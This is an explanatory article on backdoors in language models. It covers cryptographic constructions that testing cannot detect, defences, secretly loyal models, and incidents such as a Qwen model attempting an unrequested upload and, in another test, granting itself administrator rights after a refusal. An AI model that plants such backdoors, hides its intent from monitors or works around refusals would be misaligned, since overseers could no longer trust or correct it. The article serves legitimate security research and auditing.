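A company worried about a coding agent could list the payloads it fears, such as sending out credentials, and test for each without guessing a trigger, but nobody has shown that this would work. None of the behaviours in the study was a malicious tool call, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The company would also need permission to fine-tune the model and a clean model or unrelated behaviours for comparison, and its list would have to include the right payload.

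### A trigger that works like a signature

All these methods depend on the backdoor leaving some clue in the model's behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can avoid leaving one. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then sells customers a way to guarantee approval by slightly changing their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

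The backdoor uses a digital signature, a standard cryptographic tool with two keys. Someone with the secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a reasonable time, even after seeing valid signatures for many other messages.

The attacker treats every input as a message *m* followed by some further data *z*, and builds a signature checker into the model. If *h* is the honest model, the backdoored one is

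$$\tilde h(m,z)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker triggers the backdoor by replacing *z* with a valid signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain one, so the model behaves normally on them.

Suppose a random string has one chance in 2<sup>128</sup> of passing as a signature. A tester who made a billion attempts every second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of finding a string that passes. The theorem covers clever tests as well as random ones, so no efficient method can find even one input on which the two models differ. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which computer scientists call polynomial time.

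A secret phrase of eight random tokens would be just as hard to guess, but a signature has two advantages for the attacker. The model contains only the verification key, so even someone who extracts it from the weights can't work out how to trigger the backdoor. And a company that finds a triggered input in its logs can replay that input but can't use it to construct others, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

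The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

Fine-tuning may not help either. The researchers proved that any neural network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, to give the same answers but stay unchanged under gradient descent, the usual training method. A customer would probably notice if training had no effect at all, but most natural ways of building the signature checker already resist training in this way.

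The theorem does not prevent an inspector from noticing the checker in the weights, and the basic construction makes no attempt to disguise it.

### When the inspector can see everything

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a result for an inspector who has the weights and the training data, but for a much narrower class of models. One example is a network with a single hidden layer that calculates

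$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The developer draws the numbers *g*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> at random and never trains them. Training sets only the output weights *w*<sub>i</sub>.

The attacker trains this network honestly, on exactly the data the customer specified, and tampers only with the random numbers. These numbers still look like ordinary random draws but contain a faint repeating pattern in a secret direction. Adding a small secret vector to the input shifts all the cosines by about half a cycle, which reverses their signs and therefore the model's answer.

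To detect the pattern, an inspector would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier researchers had proved that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The team proved a similar result for another simple network, assuming that a different statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

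These backdoors are easier to copy, since anyone who compares one triggered input with its original learns the secret vector. More importantly, developers train all the layers of a language model, which might destroy a pattern in the initial random numbers. The researchers leave open whether such a backdoor could survive.

*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) describes a backdoor that uses cryptographic functions built from the components of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Even a defender with the weights can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, although careful inspection may reveal that the model has unusual components.

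Hiding those components too would require something like obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it without understanding how it works. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines obfuscation with signatures and proves that the resulting backdoor is undetectable. The guarantee applies to obfuscated networks, and provably secure obfuscation is still impractical. According to *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), the most conservative methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer method is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less tested assumptions.

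### When a defender can win

Recognising a trigger when it arrives is easier for a defender than finding it in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the recognition task as a game. An attacker chooses an honest function *f* that answers yes or no. The trigger is then picked at random from the usual range of inputs. The attacker builds a function *f*\* that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

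The defender needs the trigger to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger could make the two cases look identical.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender can check an input by training replacements for the suspect function. The defender collects the function's answers on a small random sample of inputs, trains a new function on them, and uses it to predict the answer for the input being checked. The defender repeats this with many samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. This works because the backdoor affects so few inputs that most samples contain no trace of it. Haselhorst and colleagues' substitute model works on a similar principle.

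The best possible chance of winning this game is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where Θ means "proportional to, within constant limits". The number *d*, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, and can do little better than guess if it is much larger.

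So a rarer trigger, which is harder to find by testing in advance, can be easier to recognise when it appears in an input. But *d* is enormous for a large neural network, and the method takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defence that runs in a realistic time exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. They also proved that no such defence exists for general circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist.

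Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow a much faster defense. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of an unusually long series of questions, and ordinary inputs rarely get that far, so the defender only has to count the questions each input goes through. No comparable method exists for language models, and the paper gives one reason why it may be hard to find one. It describes a logical formula with a backdoor in which every component regularly receives every possible combination of inputs, so a monitor looking for unusual activity in individual components would miss the trigger.

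Goldwasser and colleagues analysed another defence, which doesn't need to detect the backdoor. It adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers, which disables the trigger if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise is added can design a larger trigger, and it isn't clear how to add harmless noise to a computer program or a shell command.

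### What the theorems mean for a language model

The theorems show that, under their assumptions, no efficient set of tests can rule out every backdoor in every model. Passing such tests would therefore not justify a laboratory in certifying a model as free of backdoors.

They don't show that released models contain backdoors of this kind, or that an attacker could easily build one. A cryptographic backdoor in a language model needs a specially built component that performs exact calculations, unlike the backdoors that ordinary training produces, and the rest of the model has to work normally with that component in place. An attacker would also have to deliver a signature to each victim's agent. A trigger such as a date or a common error message needs no delivery, but a tester who happens to try the right situation can find it.

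Testing is therefore most useful against careless attackers and simple triggers. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that access to the training process could help a defender. Even in the case they describe as impossible, detection would become easy for someone who had the secret key the attacker used to build the circuit. This is a reason to ask suppliers for training data and records, although a dishonest supplier could leave out the part that would reveal the backdoor.

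### Does the refutation of a famous hypothesis change this?

The guarantees in cryptographic theorems hold only if their assumptions are true. As benwr (2026) notes in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, nobody has proved that any problem is hard in the way cryptography requires. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted a well-known assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though the theorems about backdoors did not depend on it.

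The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a solver has to set *n* variables to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. It held that every algorithm needs a time of at least 2<sup>cn</sup> for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm needs a time of about

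$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also beats the exponential limit, with a core algorithm that a Claude model found without human input.

| Result about backdoors | What the inspector has | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Signature trigger | Inputs and outputs | Reversing one-way functions |
| Network of cosines | Weights and training data | Lattice problems |
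| Other simple network | Weights and training data | Sparse principal component analysis |
| General circuits | The full circuit and the triggered input | Reversing one-way functions and seeing through obfuscation |

Each of these results requires only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem in the last column. OpenAI's algorithm is much slower than polynomial time, and its improvement over 2<sup>n</sup> appears extremely slowly as *n* grows. If we ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is still about 0.66*n* when *n* is 2<sup>100</sup>.

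The algorithm also isn't automatically useful for other problems. Someone could rewrite forging a signature as a 3-SAT puzzle, but this may add so many variables that solving the puzzle takes longer than attacking the signature directly. Computational Complexity gives this as the reason for the lack of progress on other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

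In practice, the algorithm makes no difference to a tester. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version will ever beat the programs people already use for such puzzles.

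Attacks on lattice problems matter more here, because the result for an inspector with the weights depends on those problems. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a derivation by ChatGPT that extends the new method to some structured lattice problems. On paper, the attack takes less than exponential time under stated conditions, but Smart does not claim that it is practical. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) describes an algorithm, announced by Anthropic in late November 2026, that could in theory solve some of the problems behind quantum-resistant cryptography, though he sees no immediate threat. Many of those are lattice problems, so the algorithm could be more relevant to the network of cosines than the October refutation is.

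If the lattice assumption failed, the proof for that network would no longer hold, but testing still could not detect the signature trigger as long as any one-way function exists. If all these assumptions were false, a better method might exist, but testers would still have to find it. Until then, they would have 3.4 quadrillion three-token phrases to consider.

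## Has a planted backdoor been found in a released model?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker planted a backdoor in the weights of a released model, but attackers have tampered with files distributed with the weights. The clearest example is ThreatRoundup's report of three models on Hugging Face with malicious chat templates. Anyone who opened those templates could read the attacker's instructions. Researchers also share backdoored models they made for study. In the cases that caused the most alarm in 2025 and 2026, a model or its software did something suspicious and people disagreed about why.

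An accusation of this kind usually combines four claims: that the model attempted something nobody had asked for, that it had a fixed destination, that data reached that destination, and that somebody intended all this. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) separates them in much the same way, because each needs its own evidence. In the best-known case, an Alibaba model attempted an upload, but the destination was probably not fixed, no data left, and there is no evidence that anyone planned it.

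### The upload attempt at Cohere

That case comes from *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which the Canadian AI company Cohere published on 26 October 2026. The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Fogel and colleagues also used for BadEngram. They had altered their own copy, so their experiment is not evidence about Alibaba's original. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that people had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than three million times by late October.

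Cohere was testing the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule for detecting an attack in which someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a data-transfer program, and then runs it. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not call any tools, but it then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and read the settings for looking up internet addresses. Finally, it issued a command to upload a short string to a storage bucket, a named container for files, on Alibaba's cloud in Beijing. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, adds that the model checked whether the upload had worked.

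The upload failed because the sandbox had no internet connection. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the command contained only a fixed test string, not the file list or network settings that the model had just read. With an open connection, the request would have shown the server's operator that the machine could reach the server, which an attacker might want to know before stealing anything. But a model that had merely picked up a habit of saving files to the cloud could have issued the same command.

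Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its tests. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports Cohere's estimate that a service whose agents take 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts. This assumes that customers' tasks trigger the behaviour as often as Cohere's tests did. The rate may be imprecise, since Cohere published only one trace, or step-by-step record, of an original attempt. If Cohere observed only one attempt, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about a fortieth of the observed rate to almost six times that rate.

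When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. This is some evidence against the simplest kind of backdoor, because most backdoors that researchers have planted in coding agents fire on a large majority of triggered inputs. If the prompt had contained the trigger, the second run would probably have produced the upload too. However, a backdoor could have failed to fire on the second run if it had a very low attack success rate, or if its trigger was something that differed between the runs, such as the time or the model's own earlier commands.

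### Finishing a command that someone else started

Waiting for something so rare to happen would make it slow to study, so Cohere used a technique called prefilling. Researchers gave the model the beginning of the original trace and part of a command, and had it continue the text hundreds of times.

In 23% to 36% of these continuations, the model wrote the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials, though the sandbox contained none. When Cohere added the option that makes curl save a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share containing an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common such address was an Alibaba file proxy.

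Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour it was looking for. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, notes that the jump from 4% to 92% shows how strong this steering can be. Cohere replied that the original upload attempt happened without any prefilling. This is an important point in Cohere's favour, but that attempt is the only published evidence that the model starts such uploads by itself.

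After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released the trace, the raw tokens and a script for repeating the test. The trace ends before the result of the upload. The script has the model continue the text from just before the web address, without running any command. Cornelißen reports that critics found Amazon and Microsoft hosts and some placeholders among the 64 addresses the model produced. According to Bot Mutiny, one initial sceptic who read the traces found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no sign that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent.

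### Check Point's 64 replays

To test whether the destination was fixed, the security company Check Point then replayed the moment of the upload 64 times, according to its *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Each replay gave the model the original command up to the end of the test string and let it fill in the destination. Wes reports that the model produced 52 different host strings (the part of a web address that identifies the server). Some looked like addresses on a local network, and others were invalid.

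The 64 replays produced 52 different host strings, so no single string can have appeared more than 13 times, or about a fifth of the time. A planted payload like the one Pallakonda and colleagues used would have named the attacker's server nearly every time, so it is unlikely that the model had memorised one destination for this situation. Different host strings can still lead to the same cloud company, because a bucket's name often forms part of its address. But an attacker could only read files sent to a bucket they controlled, and a model that invents a new name each time would be a poor way to collect them.

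It isn't clear whether the bucket in the original command ever existed. When Franzen's outlet, VentureBeat, sent a request to the same address, Alibaba's cloud replied that there was no such bucket, but somebody could have deleted it after Cohere's test.

In another experiment, which started earlier in the trace, Check Point swapped the order of curl and wget, a similar program, in the line where the model checks which tools are available. This changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. Because small details of the preceding text affected whether the model used the network, it is harder to treat any percentage from a replay as a fixed property of the model.

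None of these replays can show how often the behaviour begins. Let *U* be the event that the model begins an unrequested upload, and *d* a particular destination. Then

$$P(U\text{ and }d)=P(U)\times P(d\mid U)$$

A replay that starts inside the tool call supplies *U*, so it can measure only the second factor, the chance of each destination once an upload is under way. Suppose one model begins such an upload once in a million tasks and another once in ten, but both choose destinations in the same way. The replays would give the same results for both, although the second model would attempt uploads 100,000 times as often. Check Point acknowledges this limit, which also applies to Cohere's prefilled tests.

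To estimate *P*(*U*), a tester has to start from the original task, run the model without intervening, and count the uploads. For behaviour this rare, that would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

### A leftover from training?

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training. Most researchers quoted in the press thought it was a leftover. If Alibaba trained the model in simulated workplaces that stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to put files there, and could occasionally do so in the wrong setting. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer whom Franzen quotes, asked whether a future Cohere model would deserve the same suspicion if it generated code pointing to Cohere's training environment. Ivan Zhang, one of Cohere's founders, told TechCrunch that the company had seen its own models learn strange behaviours in training simulators.

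Some security specialists suggested instead that the model was producing network activity to test its detection rule. Franzen gives a good reason to doubt this. The rule was supposed to detect a download followed by running a script, but the model attempted an upload. The upload could still have been a clumsy test, but not of the rule the model had been asked to write.

The mismatch between the model's reasoning and its actions is more worrying, because a company might rely on that reasoning to monitor an agent. As Cohere put it, "A reasoning trace is not a security boundary." But the mismatch is weak evidence of concealment. According to Cornelißen, The Register reported that the same reasoning described an earlier conversation that never took place, so the mismatch may have been an error. In a separate offline test, the model tried to create a disk in the machine's memory without permission,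 then tried to get around the refusal by giving itself administrator rights in an isolated part of the system. It is hard to see how that would have helped Alibaba, and it looks more like a general habit of working around obstacles.

Cohere also has a commercial interest in the story. It sells models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider and competes with Qwen. Its post promoted its own models and called on governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers. The test came from a new security business connected with Cohere's planned purchase of AISLE. None of this makes the trace false, and Cohere let other people examine it. A more serious weakness is that Cohere published no comparison with its own models or with others such as Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi. Without one, we can't tell whether Qwen behaves unusually or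 many models would occasionally do something similar on this task.

Alibaba could say more than anyone about where the behavior came from, but it had not replied to VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October. It was not immediately available when Reuters tried to reach it outside business hours.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported a case in which the suspicious condition was much clearer. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on programming tasks. The model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the request contained no politically sensitive words, but 27.2% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The location should not have affected the code's security.

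This resembles a backdoor with political words as its trigger and insecure code as its payload. If it were one, its attack success rate would be 27.2% and its false triggering rate 19%. In 100 requests mentioning Tibet, about 19 would have produced vulnerable code anyway, and the trigger would have added about eight. Anthropic's sleeper agents, which did have a backdoor, wrote up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present. A saboteur could choose a small effect because it is easy to deny, but would be taking a risk to achieve little sabotage.

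CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code and suggested another explanation. Chinese rules require models to follow the official political line. Training a model to do this could teach it negative associations with words such as "Tibet", and those associations could affect unrelated work, including its code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike offered this explanation as a hypothesis and had no access to the training data that could confirm it. If it is correct, the insecure code is an unintended effect of deliberately training the model to treat certain subjects differently.

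For a company building software in Tibet, the extra vulnerabilities are equally dangerous either way. They would also be hard to notice, because 19% of the model's code is vulnerable even normally, so no single flawed piece would stand out. CrowdStrike found the effect only by comparing rates over many requests.

### China's warning about Claude Code

In July 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database, which the country's industry ministry oversees, warned that several versions of Anthropic's Claude Code contained a "back door" that could send users' locations and identifiers to remote servers without their consent (*China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged*, Stan, 2026). *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* (Hale, 2026) describes the software as tracking whether people were using it from China.

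The warning named versions of Claude Code, which is a harness (the software around a model), not the weights of a Claude model. A developer who connected a different model to the same version of Claude Code could still have had the tracking code, but someone who used Claude through another company's harness would not. Engineers can inspect and remove such code like any other code, which they can't do with a behaviour spread across a model's weights.

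Anthropic replied that the code was an experiment to stop illicit distillation, in which somebody trains a rival model on Claude's outputs, and said its policy already barred users in China. Anthropic therefore accepted that it had added the code deliberately, so this is the only one of the three disputes in which intent is clear. The disagreement is over whether the purpose justified the code and whether Anthropic should have told users about it. The code was not a backdoor in a model, however, and it is not evidence either way about whether Claude's weights contain one.

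### What would show intent?

In the Qwen and DeepSeek cases, the available evidence is the model's behaviour, which could have been introduced deliberately or by accident. Some further observations would make one explanation more likely than the other.

| What investigators could check | More likely if somebody planted it | More likely if it is a training artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs with and without the suspected trigger | A sharp change in a specific action | A small change, or occasional odd actions in many settings |
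| The destination | One address that an attacker controls | Varying, invalid or commonly used addresses |
| What the model tries to send | Secrets or details chosen to be useful to someone | Test strings and routine files |
| Other models on the same tasks | Only this model, and copies made from it, behaves this way | Unrelated models make similar mistakes |
| Training data | Matched examples that differ only in the trigger and the payload | Ordinary tasks that contain the same addresses or habits |
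| Messages and access records | Someone discussed the behaviour or added the examples secretly | The examples came from normal work |

The first four checks need only access to the model, but none is decisive. A careful attacker could use a test string or a public cloud service to make a backdoor look innocent, and a model can also respond consistently to one particular phrase by accident. On the evidence published so far, the Qwen incident fits the last column better on destination and content. Nobody has reported the comparison with other models.

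Training data would be much stronger evidence. Alibaba could search its records for the test string and the Beijing bucket. If they appeared in thousands of ordinary exercises about saving files, an accident would be the obvious explanation. Conversations that were identical except for one condition and one secret upload would be very hard to explain innocently. Alibaba could also retrain a smaller model without the suspect examples and see whether the behaviour disappeared, which would identify the cause but not the motive. Even proof that somebody planted the examples would not show that Alibaba knew, since an employee or an outside data supplier could have done it.

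Outsiders can't make these checks. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* scored the company zero on disclosure of how it acquires its training data, though it based its assessment mainly on the technical report for the earlier Qwen 3. The programmer Simon Willison argues that as long as training data stays closed, nobody can prove that an open-weight model won't add backdoors to the code it writes. This uncertainty protects a developer that planted a backdoor, and it also means that an innocent developer can't clear its name without opening its records.

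### What is the lack of confirmed cases worth?

In November 2026, Microsoft, whose security products many companies rely on, said that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus. But attackers could have used the method without anyone recognising it, because an investigator who found a malicious command in an agent's log would probably suspect a prompt injection first and might never examine the model's weights.

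How much an absence of cases should reassure us depends on how likely we would be to find a backdoor that was there. Let *p* be the probability we initially gave to a model having a backdoor, and *r* the probability that somebody would have found and confirmed it by now. If nobody has, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

Suppose *p* is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If people would have found the backdoor nine times out of ten, the lack of a confirmed case lowers the probability to about 1%. If they would have found it only one time in ten, the probability is still about 9%.

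*r* should be fairly high for a popular model with a backdoor that often does something conspicuous. Millions of people run such models, and some of them monitor their agents' network activity. Cohere noticed an action that occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, though only because it was recording the calls that its sandbox blocked. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent, conspicuous backdoors in widely used models.

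This argument is much weaker for a little-known adapted model that few people monitor, or for a backdoor whose payload is a subtle flaw in code. If a backdoor triggers only on a future date or on one particular company's files, its payload may never have run where an investigator could see it.

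## Who could plant a backdoor, and is the maker's country a good guide?

A backdoor could come from the model's developer, a government that compels the developer, an employee, an intruder, or a stranger who uploads an altered copy. The developer's country matters most for the risk of government compulsion. It is a much weaker guide to the other risks and no guide to what a stranger has done to a copy.

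### Access, motive and the cost of exposure

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) compare possible attackers by their motives, skills, access and the consequences they would face if caught. They focus on attacks against leading AI developers and count a company's executives among its insiders. The table below draws on their comparison, but separates the developer from its staff and adds a stranger with an altered copy of the model.

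| Culprit | Access | Likely motive | Cost of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Data, training and weights, and control over what outsiders see | Advantage over customers or rivals, or power for its leaders | Lost customers, lawsuits, perhaps the end of the company |
| A government that compels the developer | The same, through the developer's staff | Spying, sabotage or influence abroad | Diplomatic trouble and sanctions, while the developer loses its customers |
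| An employee | Whatever the job allows | Ideology, a grievance or recruitment by a foreign service | Prosecution and civil claims |
| An intruder | Whatever the stolen account or compromised system allows | Spying or sabotage, often for a state | Little, unless investigators identify the intruder |
| A stranger with an altered copy | Only that copy | Theft, mischief or spying | Often no more than a closed account |

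Banerjee and Aarne think governments are the most likely attackers, because they have the money, the skills and a record of sabotaging important technology. The main restraint is that a victim might identify them and retaliate. A government could use a developer in its own country, but it could also recruit an employee at a foreign laboratory or break into that laboratory's systems, so a model from a trusted country can still contain a backdoor.

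Executives are a particular worry because they can override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence the reviews that might expose them. Junior researchers have less authority, but they work directly with the data and weights, and their actions attract less notice.

Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals because, they argue, ransomware and data theft pay better than tampering with a leading model. That is reasonable for an attack on a major laboratory, but less so for an altered copy of a free model. ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on its credential-stealing coding model, and somebody has already uploaded models with malicious chat templates.

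They do include AI systems that might tamper with the training of their successors, though they thought models at the time probably lacked the ability. Claude models have since planted working backdoors in an experiment by Dabholkar and colleagues. Those models were following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that a model would plant a backdoor unasked.

A stranger may be able to plant a backdoor without uploading anything to a model hub. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories in 2025, which gave DeepSeek-R1 a backdoor that bypassed its safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so it isn't independent confirmation. In an earlier blog post, Banerjee described a similar trigger in Grok 4 as an accident. Grok 4's training data was full of Pliny's posts about getting around safeguards,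 and Banerjee knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public repositories.

Anyone planting a backdoor also has to choose between reach and secrecy. Banerjee imagines Chinese intelligence planting a backdoor that makes a coding agent write vulnerable code for any American project, but doubts it would stay hidden, because a trigger that common would probably come up in testing before release. A backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase would be harder to detect, but it would affect only projects that contain the phrase.

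### Models with a secret loyalty

A standard backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed payload, while a secretly loyal model covertly advances the interests of one person or group and can adapt its actions to the situation. Suppose a chief executive wants to influence legislation. A model with a standard backdoor might praise one bill whenever a prompt contained the bill's number. A secretly loyal model could slant its advice on many bills, leave an awkward fact out of a briefing and help train a successor with the same loyalty, without anyone specifying those actions in advance.

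Banerjee and Aarne call this the most severe long-term threat, although they judged that models in mid-2026 could not yet scheme in the way it would require. The attacker might use the same kind of data poisoning as for a backdoor, and the main difference is in what the trained model can do.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises an argument by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of introducing secret loyalties, though foreign adversaries or officials could also do so. That risk exists in any country where a few people control a powerful model.

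Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited version to see whether auditors could find it. They fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act. It was meant to behave normally with other users, and to refuse when the beneficiary was a different politician. This is a backdoor in the broad sense, because the behaviour appears only under a certain condition, but no fixed phrase activates it and the harmful replies vary between conversations.

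The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations that met the condition. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and in at most 1% of those about another politician. The loyalty was harder to install than a standard backdoor: in a comparison run, a fixed trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty training used about 60,000 conversations.

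Auditors who could only talk to the models tried five techniques, with 30 replies for each. They found nothing when they knew only that a secret loyalty was possible, or when they also knew what kind of conversation activated it. Once they knew which politician to ask about, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of replies. Checking the training data worked much better. A Claude model that rated samples of the training conversations could pick out poisoned examples even when they were about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher rates. But the people with access to the data are the developer's own staff, so this check offers little protection if the developer's leaders are the suspects.

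### The case for judging by origin

If no inspection can clear a model, a buyer has to rely more on what they already know about its maker. Any reason to think one developer is more likely than another to plant a backdoor therefore still mostly applies after a clean inspection.

A buyer who worries about Chinese intelligence in particular has grounds for treating a Chinese developer differently, because the state could legally compel that developer to help it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and a Chinese company has little prospect of resisting an order in an independent court. However, the law does not mention AI models, and no public evidence shows that officials have used it to order a backdoor.

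A compromised base model could affect many products at once if it is widely used. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from its site in the past year, more than any other country's. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 leading open models, find that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

Alibaba's Qwen accounts for much of this. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its open-weight models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months and that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, reports 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face alone, 2.6 times the number made from Meta's models. Downloads overstate use, since an automated system may fetch the same file many times, and many derivatives probably have few users. A backdoor in a popular Qwen model could still reach a very large number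 of products.

In November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House made the political case in *Beijing's AI Playbook* (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026), which compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because people can download, adapt and rename them, then build them into other products without disclosing where they came from. They also find that Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect.

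Case studies show how ordinary it has become for American companies to use Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, and that one of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run, and estimated that replacing one embedded model could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so nobody could tell from spending records how much they relied on these models.

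The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Running it there does not remove a backdoor in the weights, which could make an agent send data out from an American server. Most of this evidence concerns adoption and dependence, so it helps to estimate how much harm a backdoor could do but has little bearing on whether one exists.

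### The case against

A developer has a great deal to lose. Planting a backdoor makes commercial sense only if

$$G > P(F)\times P(D\mid F)\times L$$

where *G* is what the developer gains, *F* is the event that somebody finds the backdoor, *D* is the event that they can prove it was deliberate, and *L* is the developer's loss if they do.

Releasing the weights raises *P*(*F*), because the developer can't withdraw the evidence. Researchers can study a model released in 2026 with whatever methods exist in 2036. If they had a 5% chance of finding the backdoor each year, they would have about a 40% chance over ten years. If they could then prove intent one time in four, the overall chance of finding the backdoor and proving intent would be 10%. A company that stood to lose $50 billion would need to gain more than $5 billion from the backdoor to justify the risk, and stolen passwords are unlikely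 to be worth that much to it.

This argument has two weaknesses. Much of the study may come too late to help the first users. The argument also assumes that whoever orders a backdoor bears the loss, but a government might accept the ruin of a company, particularly in a war. The dispute over Cohere's Qwen test also shows how hard it can be to prove intent.

The country where a model was made is no guide to whether an altered copy is safe. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) studied models whose safeguards somebody had removed, along with the accounts that repackage them. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new releases of this kind in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. The change seems to reflect Qwen's popularity, and two prolific uploaders repackaged Chinese and Western models without distinction. A rule against Chinese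 models would reject an untouched copy of Qwen but allow a copy of Meta's Llama in which a Chinese intelligence service had put a backdoor.

Many models also have no clear country of origin. Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads on its site to models from individuals or groups without a clear geographic base. Others combine work from two countries, such as Cursor's Composer 2, an American product built on a Chinese model.

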